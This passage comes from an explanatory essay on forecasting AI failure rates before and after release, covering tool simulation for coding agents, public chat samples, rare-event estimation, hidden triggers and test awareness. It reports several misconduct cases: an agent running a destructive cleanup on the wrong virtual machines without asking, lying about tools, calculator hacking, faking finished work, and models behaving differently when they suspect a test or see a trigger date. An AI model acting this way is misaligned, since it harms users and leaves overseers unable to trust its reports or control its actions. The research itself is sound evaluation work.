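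### Simulating tools for coding agents

A chatbot's reply is mostly text, but a coding agent such as Codex reads files, runs commands, edits programs and contacts other computers, often hundreds of times in one task. To replay such a task faithfully, a developer would have to restore everything as it was at the time. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be easier, but the model could delete data or leak a password during the test.

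OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the record of the original task, so that a repeated command gets the original result
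- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of earlier commands and the responses to them
- access to network services for reading only

The original record also includes accidents, such as a service that was down that day. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. The record becomes less useful once the new model takes a different approach from the old one.

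To measure realism, the team showed another language model two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the extra help, the model mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, it did so 49.5% of the time, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result depends on the judge, which might miss differences a better one would catch. The team tried to guard against this by alternately improving the judge's instructions and the simulator's over eight rounds. Comparing simulated failure rates with real ones is the more relevant check. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, the rates of misconduct matched the real ones to roughly within the margin of error.

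OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an earlier test in which the simulator had only the original record and the copy of the code. A judge based on GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 47.5% of the time. Later judges, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, were somewhat better at telling the two endings apart, picking the simulated one 42% of the time in the next card and 42.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The simulated ending also came from a newer model than the real one did, so a judge may have been recognising a difference in how the models work rather than a flaw in the simulated tools.

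OpenAI grades misconduct by its coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. The simulations predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of the model, which is the best evidence so far that the method works for agents. In one real case, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive cleanup on them without asking.

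OpenAI forecast that GPT-6 Astra would improve on GPT-5.6 Sol. It replayed 54,218 tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at level 3 or above, compared with 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. Because there were so few flags, the 95% interval for the fall is wide, from about 30% to 69%. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Astra's reasoning also showed signs more often that it suspected a test, which makes the comparison less reliable.

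These counts also depend on the monitor. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated as level 3, OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.5 gave at least that rating 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then deleted one kind of misconduct at a time from the monitor's instructions to test how it would handle misconduct they didn't describe. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly read the cases at levels 3 and 4, so a serious new kind of failure could show up in the data as a small rise in minor failures.

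### What a forecast adds to safety evidence

On OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts, GPT-5.4 gave an acceptable reply 79% of the time. That score describes only those prompts, so nothing that happens after release could contradict it. The forecast of 36.5 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies could be checked against the real figure, which was 63.4. Enough such comparisons show readers how far to trust the next forecast. Based on those made so far, when the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate is typically between 7 and 15, but it could occasionally be 100 or more.

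Comparing the forecast with the observed rate can't detect an error that affects both equally. The same grader labels the simulated and real replies, so if it misses half of all harassment in both, the forecast will look perfect even though both figures are half the true rate. The first check on Hamilton's dollar was more independent, because David Ott assayed other coins at a new mint. OpenAI could make its check more independent by having people, or a different company's model, grade a random subset of each sample.

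A developer also has to check its forecasts against the real rates after release. In April 2026 OpenAI forecast that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would count as harassment before any of its other safeguards intervened. By July it had changed its simulation too much to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. Its July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, which is 85% lower. Most of that apparent drop must come from the change in measurement, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it ran both through the new simulation. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by keeping the April version of the simulation and running it again after release, as the fifth step requires.

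Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". A useful scorecard would list every forecast, including the wrong ones, next to the real rate and the rate predicted by assuming no change. The paper on GPT-5.4 does this for all 20 failures, so outsiders can see that the simulation was no better on average than assuming no change. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements because the conversations are private, but they could run a similar simulation on old public chats.

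## An outsider's sample: old public chats in place of private traffic

An academic, government institute or safety organisation that wants to run a deployment simulation without access to a company's private traffic has to find conversations elsewhere. It could rely on what companies publish about their traffic, but the companies choose what to include. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) point out in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic conversations, although plenty of other evidence shows that people have them.

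The best-known substitute for private traffic is WildChat, a public collection of conversations volunteers had with older ChatGPT models. It is a biased sample of what people ask chatbots today, but OpenAI has measured the same failures in WildChat and in its private traffic, so the effect of the bias is, unusually, known.

### Who is in WildChat

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and release of their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the researchers gathered about a million conversations, roughly half of them in English.

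Because the users are anonymous, Gupta and colleagues can only guess who they were. Visitors to Hugging Face probably know more about computers than most people. Free access without an account would also have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to see what explicit material the model would produce. People who needed a confidential contract summarised had good reason not to use the service.

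The most obvious distortion is the amount of fiction. Gupta and colleagues had a language model classify the 573,453 English conversations, and 34% asked for fiction, including role play and erotica. Two per cent of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and one user revised the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1%.

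ChatGPT's own traffic looks different. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. By the end of that period, 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, 24% for information, and 24% for help with writing of every kind. Two-thirds of the writing requests were for editing, translating or summarising, so original fiction can hardly have been more than a tenth of all messages. The mix was changing quickly, since a year earlier writing had been 36% and information 14%.

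*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares a later, larger release of WildChat with conversations from randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Even people who used WildChat on ten days or fewer resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its occasional ones.

| Subject | WildChat, occasional users | Bing Copilot, occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
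| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Entertainment | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Shopping | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Copilot is not a neutral standard, since it is part of a search engine and people used it largely to look things up. But this can't fully explain such large differences, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use.

### How close the forecasts came

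Sheahan and Carroll randomly sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure. They compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model.

The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, well below the 0.91 that OpenAI reported for forecasts from recent traffic, though the two figures cover different sets of models. For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude). If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be 1 or 100. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model fails twice as often as the last.

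Williams and colleagues report smaller average errors in their paper. Their WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic, and the difference is too large to be chance. The paper's figures differ from the blog post's because the paper covers only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Sheahan and Carroll's post also covers o3 and GPT-5. For misconduct such as lying about tools, the average error is 2.5 in the paper and 3.6 in the blog post.

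Predicting which of two models will do better is harder than getting a fair correlation. Predictions based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time for a given kind of failure, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests using WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, although that behavior first appeared more than a year after volunteers wrote the last of the chats. This was possible because the old chats supplied only the questions, and the hacking came from GPT-5.1's own responses.

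A rough estimate, even one with an error of 2.44, is often the only one an outsider can get. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model did as well as a simulation from recent traffic, but outsiders can do this only if they know the previous model's rates, which companies seldom publish.

### Too much fiction, too little agentic work

An analyst can correct for the excess of fiction by *reweighting*, which means counting each conversation in proportion to

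real share of its type / share of its type in the sample

Suppose that fiction is 34% of the sample but 10% of real traffic, and that a model produces disallowed content in 0.30% of fiction conversations and 0.05% of all others. A sample of 100,000 would typically contain 102 failures among its 34,000 fiction conversations and 33 among the other 66,000. The unweighted rate is 135 per 100,000, nearly twice the true one. Reweighting gives

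102 × (10 / 34) + 33 × (90 / 66) = 30 + 45 = 75 per 100,000

which is exactly right.

This works only if the analyst knows the real mix, which for ChatGPT means trusting figures that OpenAI publishes, and if fiction in the sample leads to failures as often as fiction does elsewhere. In WildChat 27% of the fiction was sexually explicit, so if a smaller share of ChatGPT's fiction is explicit, the corrected figure will still be too high. Sheahan and Carroll did not reweight the conversations, so reweighting might remove part of their error.

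Old public chats include little agentic work, in which a model uses tools or carries out a task in many steps, and reweighting can't correct for this if the sample has none. Suppose that 5% of real conversations are long tasks with tools, that the model falsely reports success in 4% of those, and that it does so in 0.05% of ordinary chats. The true rate is about 248 per 100,000. A sample made up entirely of ordinary chats gives 50, and the weight for the missing tasks can't be calculated because it would be 5% divided by zero.

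A few such tasks in the sample would hardly help. If 100,000 conversations included ten, each would have to count 500 times. About two times in three, none of the ten would contain a failure, and the estimate would be about 48. One failure would raise it to about 548. The Mint would have had the same problem with its deposits of worn Spanish dollars if hardly anyone had brought in a good one.

WildChat is close to this situation. About two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Such short conversations give a model little chance to misreport the result of a long job.

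Sheahan and Carroll picked out the six kinds of failure that seemed most connected with agentic work:

- misrepresenting finished work
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

The raw multiplicative errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other 13. A few very large misses presumably account for most of that difference, because the six made up almost a third of the forecasts and 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. Small counts can easily produce such misses. If a failure occurs 200 times in 100,000 conversations and only one case turns up in WildChat, the forecast is 200 times too low. But the six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in small counts.

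The successful forecast of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 shows that a failure on this list can still appear in old chats. A plain arithmetic question is presumably enough to provoke it, and people asked many of those in 2023.

The gap would probably be wider for a coding agent such as Codex. The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, where agentic work is much less common.

More recent chats would help only if they were the right kind. The Allen Institute has kept collecting chats, but Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later data, caused by many prompts built from identical templates for jobs such as translation. The two researchers left everything from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis because these prompts seemed to come from software rather than people chatting. Sheahan and Carroll would like public collections of long conversations in which models use tools,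 with AI companies checking them against private traffic as OpenAI did here.

### Grading without the model's reasoning

Outsiders also lack the model's raw chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for misconduct. Suppose a model gives a confident date for a battle. If the model expressed doubt about the date in its reasoning, the reply conceals uncertainty, but an outsider can't tell that from the reply alone.

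Sheahan and Carroll therefore graded the WildChat replies again, showing the grader only the final answers and any tool use. The average error in forecasts of misconduct rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. In the paper's smaller set of models, the average rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Because the comparison covers so few kinds of misconduct, that result is weak evidence that showing the grader the reasoning makes no difference.

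Outsiders are at much less of a disadvantage when estimating how often a model writes harassing messages than how often it deceives people, because OpenAI also grades harassment without the reasoning.

Other differences remained even with the reasoning hidden. OpenAI ran the models with all the safety systems it uses in ChatGPT and graded the replies with its own instructions. An outsider using the developer API may not get the same safety systems and would have to write and test new grading instructions. An independent audit could well have larger errors than OpenAI's test.

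### Ranking models from different companies

AI companies can't share private conversations with one another, but anyone can give the same WildChat prompts to all their models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four companies. They had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag replies containing anything it judged misaligned, and ranked the models by how often their replies were flagged. They did this instead of using OpenAI's list of failures because companies disagree about what a model should be allowed to write.

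They compared this ranking with scores from Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, one model, the auditor, acts out an invented situation with the model under test, and another scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, flattery and help with harmful requests. The scores came from a chart in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026). Leike, who works at Anthropic, calls this kind of audit very imperfect but the best measure so far. One of Leike's example scenarios is a shopping assistant on the dark web.

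Eleven models appeared in both rankings, though Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the models' names from the release dates on the chart. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) of 0.973, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 55 pairs of models, 53 were in the same order in both rankings.

Sheahan and Carroll had not expected a ranking based on everyday chats from 2023 to agree so closely with one based on invented emergencies. They offer two explanations but don't know which is right. A model that behaves well in ordinary conversation may also behave well when the stakes are high, in which case WildChat measures something broad and important. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

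The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. By the rule of three, a sample of 10,000 replies can easily miss any failure with a rate below 0.03%, so the WildChat ranking must reflect common faults. The rankings may also agree partly because newer models generally did better on both measures, and any two scores that improve with each release will rank the models in much the same order. Comparing models released in the same few months would be a harder test.

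An OpenAI grader may also favour OpenAI models, because the company trains them all to follow similar policies. Sheahan and Carroll, who call this "marking its own homework", repeated the grading with o3, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed places. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so it could share the bias. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring, because a grader that strongly favoured OpenAI would be unlikely to reproduce the order in a chart from Anthropic.

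Nobody in this comparison checked the ranking against the other companies' real traffic. Williams and colleagues say WildChat might predict failures in OpenAI's models better than in other companies' models, because its conversations are with ChatGPT models. They encourage other AI companies to test it against their own traffic.

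## Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Hamilton could work with an average because no single coin mattered much. A counterfeit dollar with no silver in it cost whoever accepted it one dollar, and one such coin in a thousand would have lowered the average by 0.1%, far too little for his assays to detect. Harm from an AI system can be much more uneven. Most bad replies waste a few minutes, but one command from a coding agent that wipes a hospital's records could do more damage than all those replies combined.

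Suppose a model makes a minor mistake costing $1 in one conversation in a thousand, and a severe one costing $1 million in one conversation in ten million. A billion conversations would contain about a million minor mistakes, costing $1 million in all, and about 100 severe ones, costing $100 million. A laboratory that sampled a million conversations at random would find about 1,000 minor mistakes and could estimate their rate to within roughly 6%. Its chance of finding even one severe mistake would be

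1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Nine times out of ten, the sample would therefore miss 99% of the harm. If it contained even one severe mistake, the estimated rate would be at least one in a million, which is at least ten times the true rate, so no sample of this size can give an estimate close to the true rate. By the rule of three, a sample with no severe mistakes is still consistent with a rate of up to three in a million, or 3,000 severe mistakes in a billion conversations.

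*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure probability by volume of use, and notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in expected failures. The multiplication is easy, but the probability of a rare failure is hard to estimate.

A failure rate of one in ten million can arise in two ways. Every conversation may carry a tiny chance of failure, because the model samples its words at random. Or one conversation in ten million may contain something that makes the model fail every time. Rerunning ordinary prompts can eventually reveal the first kind of failure but never the second.

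### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the queries most likely to produce a failure. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. A thousand queries may all get safe replies, but some will have been much more likely than others to produce a failure, and the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the sample grows.

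Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. A laboratory with 1,000 queries can estimate Q(1,000) directly, but not Q(1,000,000). To bridge the gap, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of only three types of distribution, and the forecasts assume the type called Gumbel. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. In a Gumbel tail, the share of queries above a high score then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

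ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative. At Q(n) the share is 1/n, so the left side is −ln n. Solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where k is −1/a and C is another constant. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it.

For example, suppose Q(100) is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and Q(1,000) is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. The tenfold increase in n halves −ln Q from 20 to 10. If the trend continues, −ln Q will be 5 at 10,000 queries and 2.5 at 100,000, where Q is about 8%. A developer who had never seen a failure would learn that the worst query in 100,000 will probably fail about one time in twelve.

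Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any replies. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50 because some misses were much larger. Forecasts were too low, the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten was too low in 72%.

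One particular sentence is a poor measure of harmful help in general, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The error was similar when they forecast whether some system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, would lead Claude to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question.

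The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion conversations is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

The method assumes that the worst queries in deployment will be more extreme examples of the worst ones in the sample. Suppose instead that one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time. A sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including the phrase, and the failure can't be predicted from the scores of the other queries. A billion queries would contain 10,000 of these failures. Jones and colleagues also assumed that people would keep asking the same kinds of question, but attackers change their queries when the first ones don't work.

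### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Another approach is to keep the query fixed and study the random variation in the replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* did this for 313 harmful requests, none worded to get around safety training. Five open models answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word fragment, and then 10,000 times with the usual randomness.

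| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B looked equally safe when each request was tried once, but not when each was tried 10,000 times. Running every request that often takes a lot of compute, and 10,000 tries are still too few to catch a failure that happens once in ten million replies.

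*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by drawing replies from an altered model that misbehaves more often. Each reply then gets a weight that undoes the alteration, much as Pinterest uses inverse-probability weights to correct for oversampling suspicious pins. If p(x) is the probability that the original model writes reply x, q(x) is the probability that the altered model writes it, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one, then the estimate from k replies is

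failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

The tester gets p(x) and q(x) by multiplying the probabilities that each model gives to the word fragments in the reply. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in ten million tries and the altered model gives it once in ten. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight, p(x)/q(x), of one in a million. The estimate is 50 × 0.000001 / 500, or one in ten million. Plain sampling would need 30 million replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

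The researchers made the altered model with a technique called *steering*. They compared the original's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text, on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the average difference to the activations while the model wrote. Weak steering leaves failures rare, but strong steering produces replies that the original would hardly ever give, so they searched for a good setting on a tenth of the requests. They could also blend the two models or switch to the original after the first few words.

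The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. 500 replies were enough to estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless questions, though it was tested on only 20 questions for each.

However, the check covered only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary replies, and the comparison for harmful requests left out requests that had produced none. The method also produced much lower estimates that nobody could check. It estimated a chance of about one in a million that Phi-4 would comply with a request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes. When another model reworded the request 25 times, the worst version had an estimated compliance rate of 19%. Plain sampling of the rewordings with the highest estimates soon produced harmful replies. A very low rate for one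 wording therefore doesn't show that similar wordings are safe.

The researchers then used extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had, to forecast the worst query in a larger set. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy. They had randomly split 7,725 rewordings of the same requests into an evaluation set and a deployment set, so both probably contained versions of nearly every request.

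Importance sampling is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. But a laboratory normally gets only one estimate, and if the altered model produces some of those replies too seldom, that estimate will almost always be too low. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, with probabilities of 1 in 10 million and 9 in 10 million. The altered model produces the first failure one time in ten but the second only one time in a million. A sample of 500 replies will almost certainly contain only the first failure, and the estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate. About one such sample in 2,000 will include the second failure, which has a weight of 0.9, and the estimate will then be roughly 1,800 times too high.

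Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to prevent this by training the altered model instead of steering it. Their procedure rewards the model for getting closer to the failure and penalises it for departing from the original's word choices. The penalty rises if the weights become too uneven. To check their estimates, they needed rare events whose true probability they could calculate, so they mostly used the appearance of a particular word in a short text. On GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, the method took over 800 times less computation than plain sampling for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, even including training. With 128 replies, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, even for events approaching one in a billion.

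The savings were smaller for more complicated events. For texts that had to contain three given words in any order, the best saving was a factor of 11, and for the more common combinations, training used more resources than it saved. Real failures are even more complicated. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even well-behaved weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

A less safe version can also help without any weighting. The tester mixes the two models' scores for each next word fragment, measures how often several mixtures fail, and extends the trend to the original model. If a mixture with 40% of the original fails one time in ten and a mixture with 60% fails one time in a thousand, each further 20 points should divide the rate by 100, giving one in ten million for the original. On harmful requests to Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method predicted which requests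 would ever succeed as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer replies. The method works only if the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line all the way to the original. If the original mostly fails in a way that the altered model doesn't, the estimate will miss those failures.

Both uses of an altered model require access to the original's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or at least to its word probabilities. An outsider who can only send messages to a chatbot usually has neither. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* describes a method that needs no altered model but still uses internal signals. The method pauses many replies partway through, drops some that look harmless, and copies those that seem to be heading for a failure. The estimate depends on recognising dangerous replies early, which is harder if a reply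 looks innocent until its last line.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) similarly breaks a rare event into a series of likelier ones. If one case in ten passes the first stage, and one in ten of the remaining cases passes each later stage, one case in ten million passes all seven. In a test on attempts to get round a model's safety training, the method's estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the test cannot show that the method is accurate to within 2.6%.

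### Reading the probability from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, framed the general problem before most of this work. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never propose, for example, a doomsday device. Let M(x) be the action the assistant proposes for input x, let C be a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for any other, and let D be the distribution of inputs. The task is to estimate

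P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), with x drawn from D

even when the probability is too small for sampling. The Center wanted a method that could do this without finding a single catastrophic input. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives an example from cryptography of why that might be possible. A hash function turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. Finding a text that produces one chosen string is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that string is easy, because all strings are about equally likely.

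Knowledge of a model's structure could help in a similar way. *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so nobody could run enough samples to see it happen. Estimating each condition separately takes only about a million samples, and the three results can then be multiplied.

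Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions is valid only if the conditions are independent. If a single unusual input triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, and the estimate would be a trillion times too low.

The Center's first experiments used language models with one to four layers and about a million parameters. The "catastrophe" was the model choosing a particular word fragment as the most likely to come next. The experimenters picked that fragment at random from those with between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-100,000 chance of being the top choice. Each method could use about as much computing as 65,000 runs of the model. The best method based on internals split the model's final internal state from each run into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, so 10,000 runs gave 100 million combinations. It beat plain sampling but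 did worse than importance sampling that searched for inputs likely to produce the chosen fragment.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found faults in both methods. Searching for inputs often found no examples of the rarest events and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Pairing the parts tended to give estimates that were too high, because the two parts were uncorrelated but not independent. Their own method, which moves towards the rare event in stages, was usually more accurate when errors in either direction counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, pairing the parts did best. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer it, but somebody using the estimates to decide which of 50 possible failures to investigate would get too many false alarms.

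The Alignment Research Center has since gone back to simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. In some tests this took less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. In some cases it also estimated, with an error below 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than a sample using the same computation could detect. But these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that an estimator would have to account for, and the present method can't. Chatbots have billions of parameters, and the Center's *AlgZoo* says that merely matching sampling on one trained model with just 432 would be "a major research breakthrough".

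### Triggers that no test reaches

*Low probability estimation*, Hilton's (2025) talk on the Center's work, describes a model that behaves well until its input contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032. A test set of conversations from 2026 contains no such evidence. Jones and colleagues' method would extend a line through the ordinary queries and predict ordinary failures. An altered model might give harmful replies to those queries, but weighting the replies by their probability under the original model would correctly make them very rare. The estimate would be accurate for the conversations tested but useless for inputs that indicate the year is 2032.

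Testers could put later dates on news articles, but a capable model might detect that other details didn't fit. Hilton suggests randomising many details at once, such as the name of the president. Testers wouldn't need to know which combination was convincing, as long as at least one was and the estimator could detect its effect from the model's internals. If the model had three components that each checked one detail, and harm followed whenever all three were active, an estimator might detect the danger without being given a convincing article.

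This makes the trigger easier to find but doesn't guarantee success. The Center concedes that the approach fails if the testers don't know about an input and can't construct it, for example because it contains the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. A perfect estimate for D is then zero, as it is for a backdoor phrase that no user types. The Center hopes eventually to build estimators that use all the information the model has about its future inputs, but none exists.

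### Using the estimates as evidence of safety

A developer has to decide what to do about rare failures even if it has no estimate of how often they occur. An estimate wrong by a factor of ten can still distinguish a failure expected once a day from one expected once in several years, and the first deserves more attention. The methods also often produce examples of the failure, which engineers can use to repair the model. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts during deployment, using new queries from each day's traffic to correct the line.

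The Alignment Research Center adds that even an imprecise estimate could expose a model that is only pretending to be safe. Such a model would deliberately cause harm whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity, so it should cause catastrophes much more often than a model that could do so only by accident. The argument is sensible, but it requires a distribution of inputs on which the model sometimes makes that mistake, and a detector that recognises the harm.

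However, the errors that matter most all lower the estimate and so make a dangerous model look safer: missed triggers, kinds of failure that the altered model seldom produces, and harmful replies graded as safe. Margins of error don't account for these errors, because they are calculated from the failures that the method did find. Developers can't easily check their estimates either because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the true rates of realistic failures aren't known. The best evidence for these methods therefore comes from single words and tiny models. Most tests also involved one reply to one message, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, and small errors in the weights multiply at every step.

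A high estimate is therefore much better evidence than a low one. If a method produces an estimate of 100 severe failures in the next billion conversations, along with examples, the developer has good reason to delay the release. An estimate of zero shows only that certain kinds of failure are probably rare under certain conditions. A safety case that includes such an estimate should describe the inputs, the altered model and the grader, and should not present the estimate as an upper bound on the risk.

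Developers could make low estimates more convincing by testing the method on failures they had planted. One team would train several rare failures into copies of a model, keeping the triggers and rates secret, and a second team would try to estimate the rates. If the second team missed half of the failures, its estimate of zero for the real model would deserve little trust. Success would be weaker evidence, because planted failures may be easier to find than those that arise on their own in training.

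## When the model recognises the test

Assaying a silver dollar does not change how much silver it was struck with. A dishonest mint master might put better coins in the box for the Trial of the Pyx, but he could not improve a coin after striking it. But a language model writes its reply after it receives the test. If something in the prompt looks like a test, the model may act differently than it would with a real user, and the tester then measures behaviour that the test helped to cause.

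Taking a larger or more recent sample doesn't remove the bias that arises when a model recognises the test, because a larger sample reduces random error and a more recent one corrects for age. If newer models are better at recognising the test, the bias can grow even though the test hasn't changed.

Suppose a is the share of test cases in which the model recognises the test. Then

measured failure rate = a × f_aware + (1 − a) × f_unaware

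where f_aware is the failure rate when the model recognises a test and f_unaware is the rate when it does not. If the model hardly ever suspects a test in real use, its real failure rate is close to f_unaware. Take an f_aware of 1% and an f_unaware of 5%. A model that recognises 10% of the test cases will have a measured rate of 4.6%. A newer model that recognises 90% of them, and is otherwise identical, will have a measured rate of 1.4%. The developer would report 70% fewer failures, and users would notice no difference.

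The bias disappears if the model behaves the same way in tests and in deployment, however often it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), calls this evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks for it in its constitution for Claude. Three claims therefore need separate evidence: that a model can recognise tests, that it says so, and that it behaves differently as a result.

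### Telling tests from real use

Laine and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in their Situational Awareness Dataset (2024). In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues focused on the question. They gave models transcripts of past interactions, some from evaluations and some from real deployments, and asked which were which. The leading models of the time answered well above chance, as Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues recount in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the design.

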